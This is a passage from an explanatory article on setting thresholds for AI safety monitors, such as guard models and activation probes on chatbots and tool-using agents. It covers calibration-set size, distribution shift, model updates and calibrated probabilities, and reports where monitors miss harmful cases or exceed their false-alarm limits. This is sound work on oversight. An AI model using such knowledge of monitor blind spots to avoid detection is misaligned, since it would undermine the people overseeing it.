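| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The calibration cases can come from ordinary traffic if the limit is on false alarms, but they must be harmful if the limit is on misses, and harmful cases are much harder to collect. Hasan used 51 to 58 toxins for each calibration and would have needed 999 for a limit of 0.1%. Gao had 23 safe groups of tasks in one experiment, which was too few for a limit of either 5% or 10%, so the monitor raised no alarms and its false-alarm rate of zero was not evidence that it worked.

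Neither version guarantees a high detection rate. With false alarms limited to about 30%, Schirmer and colleagues caught over 90% of wrong mathematics solutions using a dedicated verifier, but only about half using the language model's own token probabilities. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, a monitor based on Llama Guard caught less than 80% of the harmful ones. Schirmer and colleagues suggest combining several signals as a next step.

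### When the traffic changes

These guarantees require new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. The high-confidence version also requires the calibration cases to be independent, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten independent cases. Thresholds set on last month's data may no longer meet the guarantees if the users, languages or typical text lengths change.

In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on test tasks. For the probe, a result at least this bad would occur by chance less than once in 500 times if the test tasks had the same distribution as the tasks used to set the thresholds. A shift can also be harmless, as when a classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tuned to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations refused only 0.038% of production traffic.

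If the score distribution of harmful cases shifts by a total variation distance d, the expected miss rate can rise from α to at most α + d. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Hasan estimated distances of 0.19 to 0.44 for the families left out, which raised the 5% limit to between 24% and 49%. Even those limits aren't guaranteed, because Hasan estimated the distances by comparing rough histograms of the scores, and the estimates could be too low.

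Operators can respond to a shift by recalibrating the threshold or reweighting the calibration data. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies language models that call tools, finds that errors under a fixed threshold grow with the size of the shift. It recommends measuring the shift regularly and recalibrating when errors under the old threshold are about to exceed the limit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead gives more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. If long conversations made up 1% of the calibration set and now make up 10% of traffic, each would count about ten times as much. Large weights require more calibration cases, and errors in estimating the weights weaken the guarantee. Weighting also can't help with kinds of exchange that are absent from the calibration set.

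Updating the chatbot can change the scores even if its users behave as before. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on the internal representations of one version of a model, and that earlier work had not systematically tested whether probes remain reliable after routine updates. An operator who updates the model should at least rerun the probe on a fixed set of harmless and harmful exchanges before keeping the old threshold.

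### Whether operators need probabilities or only a threshold

The argument for using only a threshold, without calibration, is that the guarantees hold for any score. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studies when a simpler, interpretable model can safely replace a complex one. Calibration maps reduced its scores' calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06, but changed the share of cases sent to the simpler model by at most 2.5 percentage points. How well the scores ranked cases mattered much more, although calibration made the threshold less sensitive to noise.

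Thresholds are also easier to check than calibrated probabilities. An operator can set a refusal rate with unlabelled traffic. Guard models often have calibration errors above 10%, and correcting their highest scores requires labels that are hard to find. But the scores must still rank cases well near the threshold. One of Gao's AgentDojo probes ranked a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time, yet caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at a threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%.

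Probabilities are needed when one score is used to decide between several actions. A team that refuses replies at a 1% chance of harm and suspends accounts at 33% could set both score thresholds by trial and error, but would have to reset them whenever the consequences of errors or the base rate changed. Human reviewers also need to know whether a flag means a 7% or a 70% chance of harm, particularly when they have to prioritize flags from different monitors.

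A target refusal rate also doesn't depend on how common harmful exchanges are. Suppose an operator adjusts the threshold to keep flagging 0.05% of traffic, and harmful exchanges rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The system can then catch at most half of them, however well it ranks exchanges. With a fixed threshold, the monitor in the earlier example would still catch 80%, and the share of correct flags would rise from 7.4% to 44%. An operator who knows the monitor's likelihood ratios can also update its probabilities for the new base rate.
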